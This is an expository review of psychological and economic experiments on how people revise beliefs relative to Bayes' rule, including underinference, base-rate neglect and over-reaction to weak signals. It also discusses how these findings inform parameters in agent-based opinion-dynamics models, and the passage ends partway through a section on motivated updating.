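# Slow belief change and resistance to new information: the psychological evidence and its use in opinion models

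## Bayes' rule, partial revision and opinion models

Belief updating means changing how probable one thinks a claim is after receiving new information. Since the 1960s psychologists, and later economists, have measured how far people change their beliefs. Much of that work has found that people revise their beliefs in the direction the evidence supports but by less than it warrants, and on some questions hardly at all. Ward Edwards, an American psychologist then at the University of Michigan, pioneered the measurements with his student Lawrence Phillips. Edwards (2013), in *Conservatism in human information processing*, which dates from 1968, described opinion change as orderly but "insufficient in amount" and estimated that people need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one should.

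In a separate body of research, physicists, sociologists and computer scientists simulate large groups of people who influence one another, to see whether the groups end in agreement or split into camps. These simulations require a number for how far one person's opinion moves after hearing another's. Psychological experiments are an obvious source for that number, but using them is harder than it looks because slow or reluctant change can mean several different things.

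### Bayes' rule in odds form

Most of the experiments use Bayes' rule as their benchmark, the probability theorem that determines how much a given piece of evidence should change a belief. A person's prior is the probability they give a claim before the new information, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1.

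The rule also needs the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

This follows from the more familiar version of the theorem in two steps. The probability of the claim given the evidence equals P(evidence if true) × P(true) / P(evidence), and the probability that the claim is false has the same form. Dividing one by the other cancels P(evidence), which is usually the hardest term to know. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

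log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

On this scale, each piece of evidence adds or subtracts a fixed amount. Evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so it changes nothing. Edwards (1966) pointed out in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, a report for the US Air Force, that because these amounts are added, the order in which the evidence arrives makes no difference and a person can forget an item after counting it.

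Both require the items of evidence to be independent given whether the claim is true. Edwards gave a murder case as a counterexample, in which a suspect is left-handed and the fatal blow came from behind and to the left. Together, those facts are much stronger evidence than the sum of their separate weights.

### Eight red chips and four blue

Edwards's best-known illustration uses two bags of red and blue poker chips. One bag is 70% red and the other is 30% red. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before the next draw. Eight are red and four are blue. How probable is it that the chips came from the mostly red bag?

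The prior odds are 1 to 1. A red chip is 0.7/0.3 = 7/3 times as probable from the mostly red bag as from the other, so each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3. Each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7, which cancels one red chip. Eight reds and four blues therefore leave a surplus of four reds, and the odds are (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 0.97. In *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, a survey of this research for economists, Benjamin (2018) calculates the same figure from the probability of drawing eight reds in twelve draws, which is 0.231 from the mostly red bag and 0.008 from the other.

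Only the difference between the number of reds and the number of blues matters, so 104 reds and 100 blues would be exactly as strong evidence as 4 reds and no blues. Few people find this obvious.

| Red chips minus blue chips | Odds on the mostly red bag | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 5.4 to 1 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 12.7 to 1 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 29.6 to 1 | 0.97 |

According to Edwards, most people answer around 70% or 80%. An answer of 70% would be correct for a surplus of one red chip, so the typical person treats a surplus of four as if it were one.

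Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, turned this comparison into a measurement. They supposed that people in effect raise the likelihood ratio to some power c, the evidence weight, before applying Bayes' rule. With even prior odds, c is the logarithm of the odds a person states divided by the logarithm of the correct odds. For an answer of 0.70, c is log(7/3) / log((7/3)^4) = 0.25. An answer of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1 and gives a c of about 0.41. Under Edwards's rule of thumb, people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should, which puts c between 0.2 and 0.5.

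When c is 1, people update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. When c is below 1, they update less than the rule requires, which is called underinference. Older papers call it conservatism, in a sense unrelated to politics. Benjamin uses that word only for one theory of why underinference happens, which is sensible because researchers can measure how much people underinfer without knowing why.

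### A weight for the prior as well

Bayes' rule has two inputs, and people can misuse either. Grether (2017), in *Bayes rule as a descriptive model*, an economics paper from 1980, tested the claim that people ignore what they knew before the new evidence arrived. The model behind his analysis, as Benjamin writes it out, adds a second power, d, for the prior:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

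When the equation is written in logarithms, c is the weight on the evidence and d is the weight on the prior. A d below 1 means that the person treats the prior as less informative than it is, an error called base-rate neglect. Experimenters can measure c alone by making the prior odds even, as in the bag problem, because the logarithm of the odds is then 0 and d has no effect. They can measure d alone by using evidence that is equally probable under both hypotheses.

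People can give too little weight to both the evidence and their prior belief, and can then revise the belief by more than Bayes' rule prescribes. For example, a person gives a claim a probability of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1, and then meets evidence three times as probable if the claim is false. Bayes' rule lowers the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. If c, the weight on the evidence, is 0.5 and d, the weight on the prior, is 1, the person revises too little and stops at about 0.84. If d is also 0.5, the person ends at about 0.63 and has revised too much, despite underweighting the evidence, because they have also underweighted their prior. The size of a belief change therefore does not directly measure how much weight the evidence received.

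Benjamin treats c and d as descriptions of behaviour in a given problem and expects them to vary between problems. A c of 0.25 for an answer about those bags is therefore not a general constant of human thinking.

### Slow change that obeys Bayes' rule

Change can also be slow because the evidence is weak. Suppose the bags are 55% and 45% red. A red chip now multiplies the odds by only 55/45, or 1.22, so the first one should move a perfect reasoner from 0.50 to 0.55. Reaching 0.97 takes a surplus of about 17 red chips instead of four. The surplus grows by one chip every ten draws on average, so this takes about 170 draws, compared with about ten for the 70–30 bags. An observer might well call this reasoner stubborn, even though they update exactly as Bayes' rule requires (c = 1).

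Much everyday evidence is weak, like a chip drawn from one of the 55–45 bags. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, note that people in important real settings often receive a steady stream of weak signals. In their experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, people reacted too strongly to weak signals and too little to strong ones. If that holds generally, someone whose view drifts slowly over a year of minor news may be overreacting to every item. Underinference can be identified only when the likelihood ratio is known, so much of the evidence for it comes from experiments with bags of chips.

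### Agent-based models and the averaging rule

An agent-based opinion model simulates many individuals, called agents, who revise their opinions as they meet one another. The modeller sets the rules for single encounters and observes what happens to the group. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), sorts the outcomes into types such as consensus, fragmentation into several clusters, and polarization. An opinion in these models is usually a position on a scale, like the 0-to-10 answers in many social surveys, and there may be no true answer for it to approach.

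The simplest rule for such a scale is

new opinion = old opinion + α × (opinion heard − old opinion)

The influence weight α is the fraction of the distance to another opinion that a person moves after hearing it. Psychologists call it the weight of advice. At 0 the person never changes, and at 1 they adopt whatever opinion they hear. If someone at 20 on a 100-point scale hears an opinion of 80 and α is 0.3, the new opinion is 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 38. Some papers write this fraction as ε, which other papers and the chapters on models below use for a different quantity.

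α and c are not interchangeable, because the two rules can give different results for the same encounter. Suppose two people each privately draw one red chip from the chosen bag in the 70–30 problem, so each correctly assigns a probability of 0.70 to the mostly red bag. If they then tell each other what they drew, Bayes' rule combines the evidence from the two chips and raises both probabilities to 0.84. The averaging rule leaves both at 0.70 for any α, because they are already equal.

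### Four things that look like slow change

Four processes could explain why a person's belief hardly changes after one message, and they lead to very different beliefs as more messages arrive.

Under the averaging rule, a person moves part of the way toward each opinion they hear, which slows change without stopping it. The person who started at 20, with an α of 0.3, reaches about 78 after hearing 80 ten times.

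**Underinference** means revising a belief less than Bayes' rule requires. Someone with a c of 0.25 will still become nearly certain that the bag is mostly red, but needs four times the surplus of red chips to get there. An α on its own implies no such shortfall, because moving 30% of the way towards another person's view may be too little if they know more and too much if they are guessing.

**Stubbornness** here means a lasting pull back towards one's initial opinion, whatever one hears later. The best-known version is the Friedkin–Johnsen model, named after the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen, in which the initial opinion keeps a share of the weight at every step. Give the starting point of 20 a weight of 0.2 each time, keep α at 0.3, and the person settles at about 53. A thousand further repetitions of 80 will not shift them. (Modellers also use "stubborn"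 for agents who never change at all, which is a special case.)

**Refusing some information outright** is a feature of models with a confidence bound, ε, in which an agent ignores any opinion more than ε from its own. With a bound of 30, the person at 20 ignores 80 but moves normally on hearing 45. Biased processing is a milder, related effect in which people accept information more readily when it agrees with their present opinion.

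One observation is often not enough to tell these apart. After a single message, the stubborn person above and a person with no pull to the past and an α of 0.24 are both at 34.4. Ten messages later, the stubborn person is at 53 and the other at 76. Group averages give even less information. If each member of a group has a 24% chance of adopting the opinion of 80 and otherwise stays put, the expected average after one message is again 34.4, though nobody in the group holds that opinion. Modellers use "inertia" for the probability that a person does not change their opinion at a given encounter. Researchers need individual answers to distinguish inertia from partial movement, and repeated answers to detect stubbornness.

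### Why modellers need a value for α

Starnini and colleagues note that in the plain averaging model everybody eventually agrees for any value of α strictly between 0 and 1. The value determines how long that takes. If two people each move 10% of the way towards the other at every meeting, a third of their disagreement is left after five meetings. At 30%, about 1% is left. A modeller who wants to predict next year's survey needs to know which of these rates is closer to the truth.

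Calibration means choosing parameter values from data, and validation means checking the model on data not used for that choice. Calibrating α from records of who met whom is difficult. In *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*, Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025) generated artificial data from a model with both a confidence bound and an influence weight (their "convergence rate"), so that they knew the true values. They tried to recover those values by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The estimate of the confidence bound had a small bias that vanished as the record of meetings grew longer, but the estimate of the influence weight stayed too high. They suspect this is because only successful meetings, those in which the agents actually influence each other, provide information about the influence weight.

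They had the starting opinions and the outcome of every meeting, which no survey provides. The European Social Survey, for example, puts the same questions to new samples in many countries, so it shows only how opinions are distributed at each round. Research reviewed by Starnini and colleagues finds that such distributions barely change from year to year, even though surveys that return to the same people find that individuals often change their answers. Calibrating on distributions alone therefore risks mistaking changes that cancel out for no change. In *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models* (2026), most of the models calibrated on the European Social Survey "froze", meaning that their prediction for the following year was a copy of the previous year's data. An experiment avoids this problem by recording a person's opinion before a message, the message itself and the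 opinion afterwards, which is enough to calculate α for that encounter.

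## Experiments with coloured chips and known odds

In the 1960s psychologists began to measure underinference with problems like the one about the eight red and four blue chips, and in many of the experiments someone drew real chips in front of the participants. Participants know everything Bayes' rule requires, and the experimenter can compare their answers with the correct one.

The usual version has two bags with the colour proportions reversed, like the 70–30 bags. The share of the more common colour, 0.70 in that example, determines how strongly a single draw favours one bag. If the prior odds are even, it is also the correct probability for the favoured bag after one draw. Experimenters vary this share, the number of draws and the prior odds. They either show the whole sample at once or draw the chips one by one and ask for a new answer each time.

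### From poker chips to paid experiments

Most of these experiments date from 1964 to 1973, after Phillips and Edwards had started the work. Few economists know them, which Benjamin attributes to later changes in research. Edwards moved on to designing computer programs that would apply Bayes' rule for people. Amos Tversky, whom Edwards had mentored, gave a guest lecture on conservatism to Daniel Kahneman's class in 1968–69. Kahneman doubted the idea because people in everyday life jump to conclusions on very little evidence. The two began working together, and their research led psychologists to replace the chips with short written stories about taxis, lawyers and bank tellers.

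Grether revived the chip experiments in 1980, in what Benjamin identifies as the first economics experiments on belief updating. He wanted to know whether Kahneman and Tversky's claims held for people with practice at the task and money at stake. With a physical draw, participants had no missing details to fill in. His paper did not mention the earlier psychology experiments. Grether told Benjamin that early drafts had cited them and that he recalled a referee asking him to remove the references. Later economists built on Grether's work, although psychologists had already identified most of the main regularities.

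### Sixteen papers combined

Benjamin pooled the 16 papers he could find that used two mirror-image bags and reported enough detail to compute the correct answers. For every problem with even prior odds, he plotted the logarithm of participants' odds against the logarithm of the correct odds. Bayesian answers would lie on a line with a slope of 1. Participants' answers had a slope of 0.20 (standard error 0.063), which is an average value of c. In experiments that paid participants for accuracy, the slope was 0.38 (standard error 0.028).

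If evidence should move a person from 50% to 97%, someone with a c of 0.20 reaches only about 66%, and someone with a c of 0.38 about 78%. Money reduces the shortfall but does not remove it.

Both slopes depend heavily on the problems with the most evidence, because the points furthest along the axis have the most influence on the slope of a fitted line. People do much better after a single draw. Benjamin found 16 such problems, in which the mean ratio of participants' log odds to the correct log odds was 0.70. In the seven that paid participants for accuracy, the ratio was 0.86, which means answering about 67% when the correct answer is 70%. The 0.86 has a standard error of 0.078, so it is less than two standard errors from 1 and would be weak evidence of bias on its own. Nearly all the other single-draw experiments, which did not fit Benjamin's criteria, also found underinference, though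 often only a little.

Underinference gets worse as samples grow. Nine papers varied only the number of draws, and all of them found this effect. The pooled averages are less regular for small samples (0.73 for two draws, 0.98 for three, 0.52 for four, 1.06 for five), presumably because they come from different papers that used different bags.

### Six, twelve and sixty cards

Kahneman and Tversky gave the starkest demonstration in 1972, using hypothetical decks of cards. In one deck, two-thirds of the cards are marked a and one-third b, and the other deck has the reverse. Someone has picked a deck at random and drawn some cards, twice as many a's as b's. They gave different groups different sample sizes and asked for the probability that the cards came from the mostly-a deck. The last column of the table gives the c that each median answer implies.

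| Cards drawn | Correct answer | Median answer | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a's, 2 b's | 80% | 68% | 0.54 |
| 8 a's, 4 b's | 94% | 70% | 0.31 |
| 40 a's, 20 b's | 99.9999% | 70% | 0.06 |

The correct odds rise from 4 to 1 to about a million to one, but the median answer hardly changes. The proportion of a's is two-thirds in every sample. When Kahneman and Tversky changed the decks so that five-sixths of the cards in one deck were a's, which makes each card much stronger evidence, the median answer for all three samples was 70%. Benjamin suggests that the typical participant may have reported the proportion in the sample.

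Most experiments find something less extreme. The correct log odds are the product of three quantities: the number of draws, the surplus of one colour as a share of the draws, and the log likelihood ratio of a single draw. Under Bayes' rule each has a power of 1. Benjamin let the powers differ and estimated 0.85 for the surplus share, 0.41 for the number of draws and 0.39 for the log likelihood ratio. So people use the proportion nearly as they should but respond only partly to the other two quantities. Quadrupling the number of draws at the same proportion should quadruple the log odds, but by this estimate participants' log odds grow by a factor of about 1.8.

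### Chips drawn one at a time

Evidence in real life usually arrives in pieces. Neither the grouping nor the order of the evidence changes a Bayesian's final belief, but grouping could make a great difference to people who revise their beliefs fairly well after seeing one chip and badly after seeing sixty at once.

Only two papers directly tested whether grouping signals affects beliefs, and both found that it did. Kraemer and Weber (2004) showed some participants a single sample of three a's and two b's, and others the same five signals as two samples, one with only a's and one with only b's. Average beliefs differed, but only marginally. Shu and Wu (2003) found that people who saw ten signals one at a time ended with a different belief from people who saw them two or five at a time. Benjamin therefore tentatively concludes that people revise after each batch and treat their latest belief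 as the new prior. They do not seem to keep a running total and judge it afresh at each step.

People still underinfer when chips are drawn one by one. In essentially every such experiment, their final beliefs were less extreme than Bayes' rule required. Eight papers estimated both weights from such data. Benjamin's average, which counts precise estimates more heavily, is 0.53 for c and 0.88 for d, the weight on the prior. The estimates of c range widely, from 0.25 to 1.23, and one of the eight papers asked people about their own scores on an IQ quiz, where they may care about more than accuracy.

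Several papers analysed participants individually and found that between a third and a half did not change their answer at all after receiving a signal. The averages hide this, which matters for anyone who wants to simulate individuals. Coutts (2017) concluded that these non-movers accounted for the low weight on the evidence. Other researchers excluded non-movers and found that the remaining participants still moved too little. Underinference in chip experiments therefore probably combines inertia and partial movement, in proportions that researchers have not settled.

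### Forgetting where one started

Even a d as close to 1 as 0.88 limits how sure a person can become, because they apply it again at every step. Suppose someone with Benjamin's average weights watches a very long series of draws from the mostly red 70–30 bag. Their log odds shrink by 12% at each step and gain about 0.18 from the average chip, and the two effects balance at odds of roughly 4.5 to 1. Their belief that the bag is mostly red therefore stays around 82%, moving up and down with the latest few chips, whereas a Bayesian soon becomes practically certain.

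A person with a low d can easily look stubborn, but their opinion returns towards 50%, not towards their initial opinion as a stubborn person's would. Their initial opinion fades along with everything else they learned early on. A low d therefore gives recent signals extra influence, which several experiments have found. Others have found that the earliest signals count for more than those in the middle, which a low d cannot explain. No experiment has set out to measure both effects together.

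Base-rate neglect is stronger when participants see the whole sample at once. Across the pooled papers, Benjamin estimates d, the weight on the prior, at 0.60 (standard error 0.066), and at 0.43 (0.086) where experimenters paid for accuracy. Participants paid for accuracy put more weight on the evidence and, if anything, less on the prior.

Evidence that supports a possibility can make people less confident in it. Griffin and Tversky (1992) told participants that one of two possibilities had a prior probability of 90%, then reported a sample of ten signals, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the right possibility. When the sample split five to five, it carried no information and the answer should have stayed at 90%, but the median answer fell to 60%. When six of the ten signals supported the favoured possibility, the correct answer rose to 95%, but the median answer was 70%.

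Merely asking people to revise an estimate may be enough to change it, even without new evidence. Troutman and Shanteau (1977) drew two beads and asked participants which box they came from. On average, participants gave the box favoured by the beads a probability of 69.9%. The experimenters then drew no beads and asked again, and the average fell to 66.9%. When the empty draw came first, participants correctly stayed at 50%, so they understood that it gave no information.

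The best-known written example is Kahneman and Tversky's cab problem. In a city where 85% of cabs are blue and 15% are green, a witness who is right 80% of the time identifies the cab in a hit-and-run accident as green. The probability that it was green is 41%. When Maya Bar-Hillel gave the problem to high school graduates in 1980, 36% answered 80%, which is the witness's accuracy and ignores the prior, and only about a tenth came close to 41%. Tversky and Kahneman found that people neglected the prior far less when told that blue cabs cause 85% of the accidents, which makes the prior look relevant to this crash.

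Practice has limited effect. Martin and Gettys (1969) told some participants the correct probability after each problem and detected no learning over 200 trials, except perhaps at the very start. Donnell and DuCharme (1975) eliminated underinference this way, mostly within ten problems. But when the same participants were given a new problem that untrained people tend to get right, they overshot, because they had learned to give more extreme answers rather than to weigh evidence.

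### Weak signals and strong ones

Benjamin found that the strength of a draw enters with a power of only 0.39. If people barely distinguish strong draws from weak ones, they may treat very weak draws as stronger than they are. Until recently nobody had tested this. In all the earlier papers in Benjamin's survey that gave people one draw from mirror-image bags, the more common colour made up at least 60% of each bag.

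Augenblick and colleagues ran an online experiment with 500 people. Participants saw one card from a green or a purple deck, each equally likely, and judged which deck it came from. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, which made mental arithmetic difficult, and the share of the more common suit ranged from 0.505 to 0.953. Each person answered 12 such questions, and more accurate answers gave them a better chance of a $100 bonus. Almost all participants revised their beliefs in the right direction. They treated the weakest evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong as it was. The average answer was correct when the share was 0.64.

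Augenblick and colleagues explain this with a model in which a person knows which way a signal points but not how far it should move them. A signal's strength is the absolute value of its log likelihood ratio. The person forms a rough estimate of this strength that is right on average. Because they know the estimate is rough, they settle on a value between it and the strength they would expect of a typical signal. They therefore tend to overestimate the strength of weak signals and underestimate that of strong ones.

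If both the true strengths and the errors in the estimates follow log-normal distributions (their logarithms follow bell curves), the average perceived strength works out as

perceived strength = k × S^β

where β lies between 0 and 1 and falls as the estimates get noisier. Dividing by S gives the evidence weight, c = k × S^(β−1), which shrinks as the signal gets stronger. It equals 1 at the strength k^(1/(1−β)). The card experiment gave a k of 0.88 and a β of 0.76. Putting those values into the formula gives the following typical answers after a single card.

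| Share of the commoner suit (also the correct answer) | Answer implied by the model | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.3 |
| 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 |
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.68 |

The errors for weak signals are tiny in percentage points, which may be one reason earlier researchers did not look for them. These errors add up only when there are many weak signals.

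When the two decks were identical and the card therefore carried no information, 96% of answers were exactly 50%. This is evidence against the explanation that participants dislike answering 50% or choose the nearest round number. A follow-up with another 500 people set the prior probability of the green deck at a half, a third or a quarter, and found the same pattern with a crossover at 0.68.

The model also implies that people with noisier estimates should show the effect more strongly. The researchers could not observe the noise, so they used stand-ins for it. The effect was stronger in earlier rounds, among people who gave less consistent answers, and among those who scored low on a short test of reflective reasoning. It was also stronger among people who said they were unsure of their answers, though that estimate was less precise.

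### Basketball fans and option traders

People may reason differently about things they understand than about card problems, which resemble a maths exam. To test this, Augenblick and colleagues recruited 500 basketball fans and described moments in an imaginary professional game, giving the score, the time left and whether the next shot went in. They compared the fans' judgements with a calculator built on past games. A late basket is stronger evidence of who will win than an early one, but fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the weight the calculator implied and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of it. The switch from overweighting to underweighting came around the third quarter.

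To study beliefs with real money at stake, the researchers used market prices. Nobody knows the correct probability in a market, so they relied on a property that Bayesian beliefs have whatever the evidence is. The uncertainty of a belief p is defined as p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0 at certainty, and its movement is the sum of its squared changes. On average, the movement of a Bayesian's beliefs equals the fall in their uncertainty.

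The 70–30 bags show why this works. A Bayesian who starts with a belief of 0.5 that the bag is mostly red moves to 0.7 after seeing one red chip. When the experimenter reveals the bag, the belief jumps to 1 with probability 0.7 or to 0 with probability 0.3. Expected movement is 0.04 for the first step and 0.21 for the second, a total of 0.25, which equals the initial uncertainty. The expected total is 0.23 for someone who underinfers and moves only to 0.6, and 0.31 for someone who overinfers and moves to 0.8. Movement above the initial uncertainty is therefore a sign of overreaction, and movement below it is a sign of underreaction.

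Augenblick and colleagues applied this to more than five million bets on about 260,000 sporting events, and to about twenty years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Options are in effect bets on where the index will stand on a fixed date. The probabilities implied by prices moved too much far from the end of a game or the expiry of an option, when each piece of news is weak evidence about the outcome, and generally too little near the end. The switch came around the end of the third quarter in basketball, as it had with the fans, and about ten days before expiry for options.

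The market evidence is less direct than the laboratory evidence. Prices reflect attitudes to risk as well as beliefs, and base-rate neglect also tends to produce too much movement. The market evidence is persuasive because the same reversal appears in card games, basketball, betting and finance, and because the model's simulated price paths resemble real ones when it uses values estimated from the card games.

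### Why people stop short

Psychologists in the 1960s had three explanations for underinference. All three assume that it is a mistake, but they differ on where the error occurs. Some researchers have since suggested that participants distrust the experimenter, in which case underinference may not be a mistake.

People may misjudge how probable a given sample is from each bag and then reason correctly from the wrong figures. Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards tested this in 1968 by asking participants both to draw inferences and to estimate how often each sample would turn up. For samples of five and eight chips, participants judged lopsided and balanced samples to be closer to equally likely than they are. Their inferences matched what Bayes' rule gives when applied to those estimates, which supports this explanation, although the study had only 24 participants. But a person told that 70% of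 the chips are red presumably knows that one draw has a 70% chance of being red, so the explanation predicts no error after a single draw. On average, people make a small one.

Phillips and Edwards preferred the view that people judge the chips correctly but give them too little weight when combining them with what they already believe. That could explain why people make errors after a single draw and larger errors with larger samples, since more items are harder to combine. It also fits experiments in which participants supplied the likelihoods themselves, for instance how probable certain reconnaissance reports would be if war were coming, and then changed their beliefs less than their own figures implied. Benjamin is cautious about those experiments because participants' figures may be rough guesses, in which case applying Bayes' rule to them as if they were exact gives the wrong benchmark.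 The researchers also generally assumed that the reports were independent without properly checking that participants thought so.

The remaining suggestion from that period is that people avoid answers near 0% or 100%, whatever they privately conclude. This fits the results of DuCharme (1970), who found nearly perfect answers when the correct odds were modest and overly cautious ones only when the odds were extreme. But if this were the full explanation, people would give the same response to any two problems with the same correct answer, and in Griffin and Tversky's experiment they did not. Three a's out of three, four out of five, six out of nine and ten out of seventeen all have the same correct answer, because each sample has a surplus of three a's, but the median response became less extreme as the sample grew.

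None of the three explains why people would overinfer from a weak signal. A model of noisy perception does, provided people are sure which way the signal points. If they were unsure of the direction too, they would shade their answers towards no change and underinfer from nearly every signal. But noise about strength does not explain everything. In a separate part of their card experiment, Augenblick and colleagues found that people reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength, and the gap was about the same at every strength. Handling several items seems to make people underinfer further, whether because they misjudge the sample or because they combine it badly.

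Limited attention becomes important when there are more than two bags. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, argue that people faced with many possibilities concentrate on the one that best fits what they have just seen. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be any of five types, with a 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70% chance of rising in price. If it rises, the probability that it is the 70% type should go from 20% to only 28%, because the middling types could easily have produced a rise too. Someone who thinks mainly about the 70% type will raise their estimate by much more.

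In their experiments, most participants underreacted when there were two bags. With three bags most overreacted, and the overreaction grew steadily up to eleven bags. Noisy processing alone described the two-bag answers well but the three-bag answers poorly. Noise and selective attention combined described the answers far better than either did alone. Even with two bags, people overreacted to a draw that went against a strong prior and underreacted to one that agreed with it. Two equally likely bags, the standard design since Edwards, are close to the ideal conditions for finding underinference.

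### Inferring a state and forecasting an outcome

Economists who study surveys of investors and professional forecasters often report overreaction to news, which is hard to reconcile with decades of chip experiments. The type of question may be part of the reason. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2024) showed participants one month's share price growth for a firm that was either good or bad. Growth varied randomly around 100 for good firms and around 0 for bad ones. Using the same information, the same participants stated the probability that the firm was good in one part of the experiment and forecast next month's growth in another.

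The two answers should be the same number, because someone who thinks the firm has a 70% chance of being good should forecast 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. But when participants inferred the type of firm, 61% of answers showed underreaction and 24% showed overreaction, compared with 40% and 54% when they forecast growth.

People seem to use different shortcuts for inferences and forecasts. Mistakes in the extra step that forecasting takes do not seem to explain the gap, which hardly changed when Fan and his co-authors showed participants their own earlier probability while they made the forecast. Participants did not move from the prior at all in 30% of inference answers and 22% of forecasts. Two other habits appeared in the forecasts. In 20% of them people answered 100 after good news and 0 after bad, as if they were certain of the type of firm, and in 12% they repeated the growth figure they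 had just seen.

The researchers think people rely on whichever available number most resembles the one they have to give. A growth figure resembles a forecast but not a probability. When the researchers reworded the inference question so that the quantities resembled each other more, participants used the shortcuts there too, and the gap narrowed. The gap also narrowed when participants estimated growth in a past month rather than a future one.

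### No single value of c

An opinion model that gives every simulated person a c of 0.38, Benjamin's figure for paid experiments, would get even the direction of people's error wrong when evidence is weak. Suppose a person starts at 50% and receives ten independent signals in a row that all point the same way, each as weak as a card from the deck with a share of 0.51, and builds each revision on the last. A Bayesian would end at 60%. A person with a c of 0.38 would reach 54%, and one with the 1.9 that Augenblick and colleagues' estimates imply for signals this weak would reach 68%.

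A curve that lets c fall as strength rises is a better description, but the curve also varies between settings. Augenblick and colleagues estimate that c equals 1 at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 in the first card experiment, 2.1 in the second and only 1.2 among the basketball fans. This variation would be expected if people pull their estimates towards whatever strength seems typical in a given setting, though Augenblick and colleagues do not fully explain how people arrive at that typical strength. A value of c measured with chips therefore applies to evidence of roughly the same strength, presented in much the same way, and to people answering the same kind of question.

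## Experiments with welcome and unwelcome news

Participants in a chip experiment have no reason to hope for one bag over the other, but people do care how clever they are and whether they will get cancer. Since around 2010, economists and psychologists have tested whether caring about the answer makes people revise their beliefs even less than they do with chips, and whether good news moves people more than equally strong bad news. In most of these experiments people revise their beliefs by small amounts, but good news has the larger effect in only some of them.

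### Feedback on one's own rank

Someone who overrates their own intelligence may have reasoned correctly from flattering evidence. To distinguish biased reasoning from misleading evidence, experimenters need feedback of known reliability. In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Möbius, Niederle and colleagues gave 656 undergraduates an IQ test, then gave them noisy feedback of this kind and tracked their beliefs about how they had done relative to others.

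*Responsiveness to feedback as a personal trait* (Buser, Gerhards and van der Weele, 2018) built on this design with 297 students at Aarhus University in Denmark. The students spent five minutes on puzzles and then stated the probability that they had scored in the top half of a group of eight. The payment rule made an honest answer the most profitable on average. A computer then showed them a ball from an urn that held seven black balls and three red ones if they were in the top half, and seven red and three black if they were not. A black ball was good news, with the same likelihood ratio of 7/3 as a red chip in the 70–30 problem. The students restated their probability after each of six balls. They did this for three tasks (pattern puzzles, anagrams and sums), which gave 18 revisions per person.

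About a quarter of the revisions were zero, and about a tenth went in the wrong direction. The researchers estimated the same weights as in the chip experiments, d for the prior and c for the evidence, but estimated c separately for good and bad news.

| Answers included | d | c, good news | c, bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, except tasks where the person reached 0% or 100% | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
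| Also excluding tasks with a wrong-way revision | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| As above, first four balls only | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

For a student who starts at 54%, the average starting belief, Bayes' rule gives 73% after one black ball and 33% after one red ball. The weights in the last row give 64% and 44%. The weights in every row show that these students revised too little.

The asymmetry appears only in the top row. Whether to believe it depends on why people sometimes moved their beliefs in the wrong direction. Careless slips should be equally common after good and bad news, but these moves were about twice as common after bad news, so Buser and colleagues think self-serving motives explain some of them. Excluding those answers may therefore remove part of the bias. However, students were more likely to ignore good news completely than bad news, which is hard to explain by a simple wish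 to think well of oneself.

Möbius and colleagues found a stronger asymmetry, which remained when they excluded wrong-way answers. In the published version of *Managing Self-Confidence*, they report that people gave substantially more weight to positive feedback than to negative and revised their beliefs too little overall. Both biases were much weaker in a control experiment unrelated to the participants' abilities.

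Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, studied people's beliefs about how they ranked in intelligence and beauty. After good news, participants followed Bayes' rule fairly closely. After bad news, they paid little attention to how strong the signal was, revised their beliefs less predictably, and tended to avoid learning more. The direction of the news made no difference in a neutral control task. According to Barron (2020), in *Belief updating*, Eil and Rao found this asymmetry for beauty but not for IQ.

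The evidence is less clear that people underinfer more about themselves than about chips. The 0.46 to 0.48 in the last row is close to Benjamin's average of 0.53 for chips drawn one at a time. Comparisons within a single experiment are more informative, and the control experiment by Möbius and colleagues does suggest that people underinfer more about themselves. Buser and colleagues also found that the same student revised less on tasks that mattered more in their field of study, though the effect was small and statistically weak. The students' starting beliefs were clearly higher on those tasks.

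### Money at stake

People can want something to be true for reasons unrelated to self-image. Barron tested this with 222 people in London and Berlin, using one urn with five blue balls and three red and another with the reverse. He told participants the prior probability that the urn in use was the mostly blue one, which ranged from one-sixth to five-sixths, and asked for their new estimate after each of five draws. In two of the three groups, participants received £10 if the urn was the mostly blue one and 10p otherwise, so each blue ball was good news. The third group received 10p either way.

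A stake like this can distort the probabilities people report, because participants also earned money for accurate answers. A cautious person with a £10 stake on the blue urn could hedge against losing by reporting too low a probability for that urn. Barron therefore asked the same people to report probabilities they already knew, such as a 75% chance, under the same payment rule. He used the distortion in those answers to correct the others.

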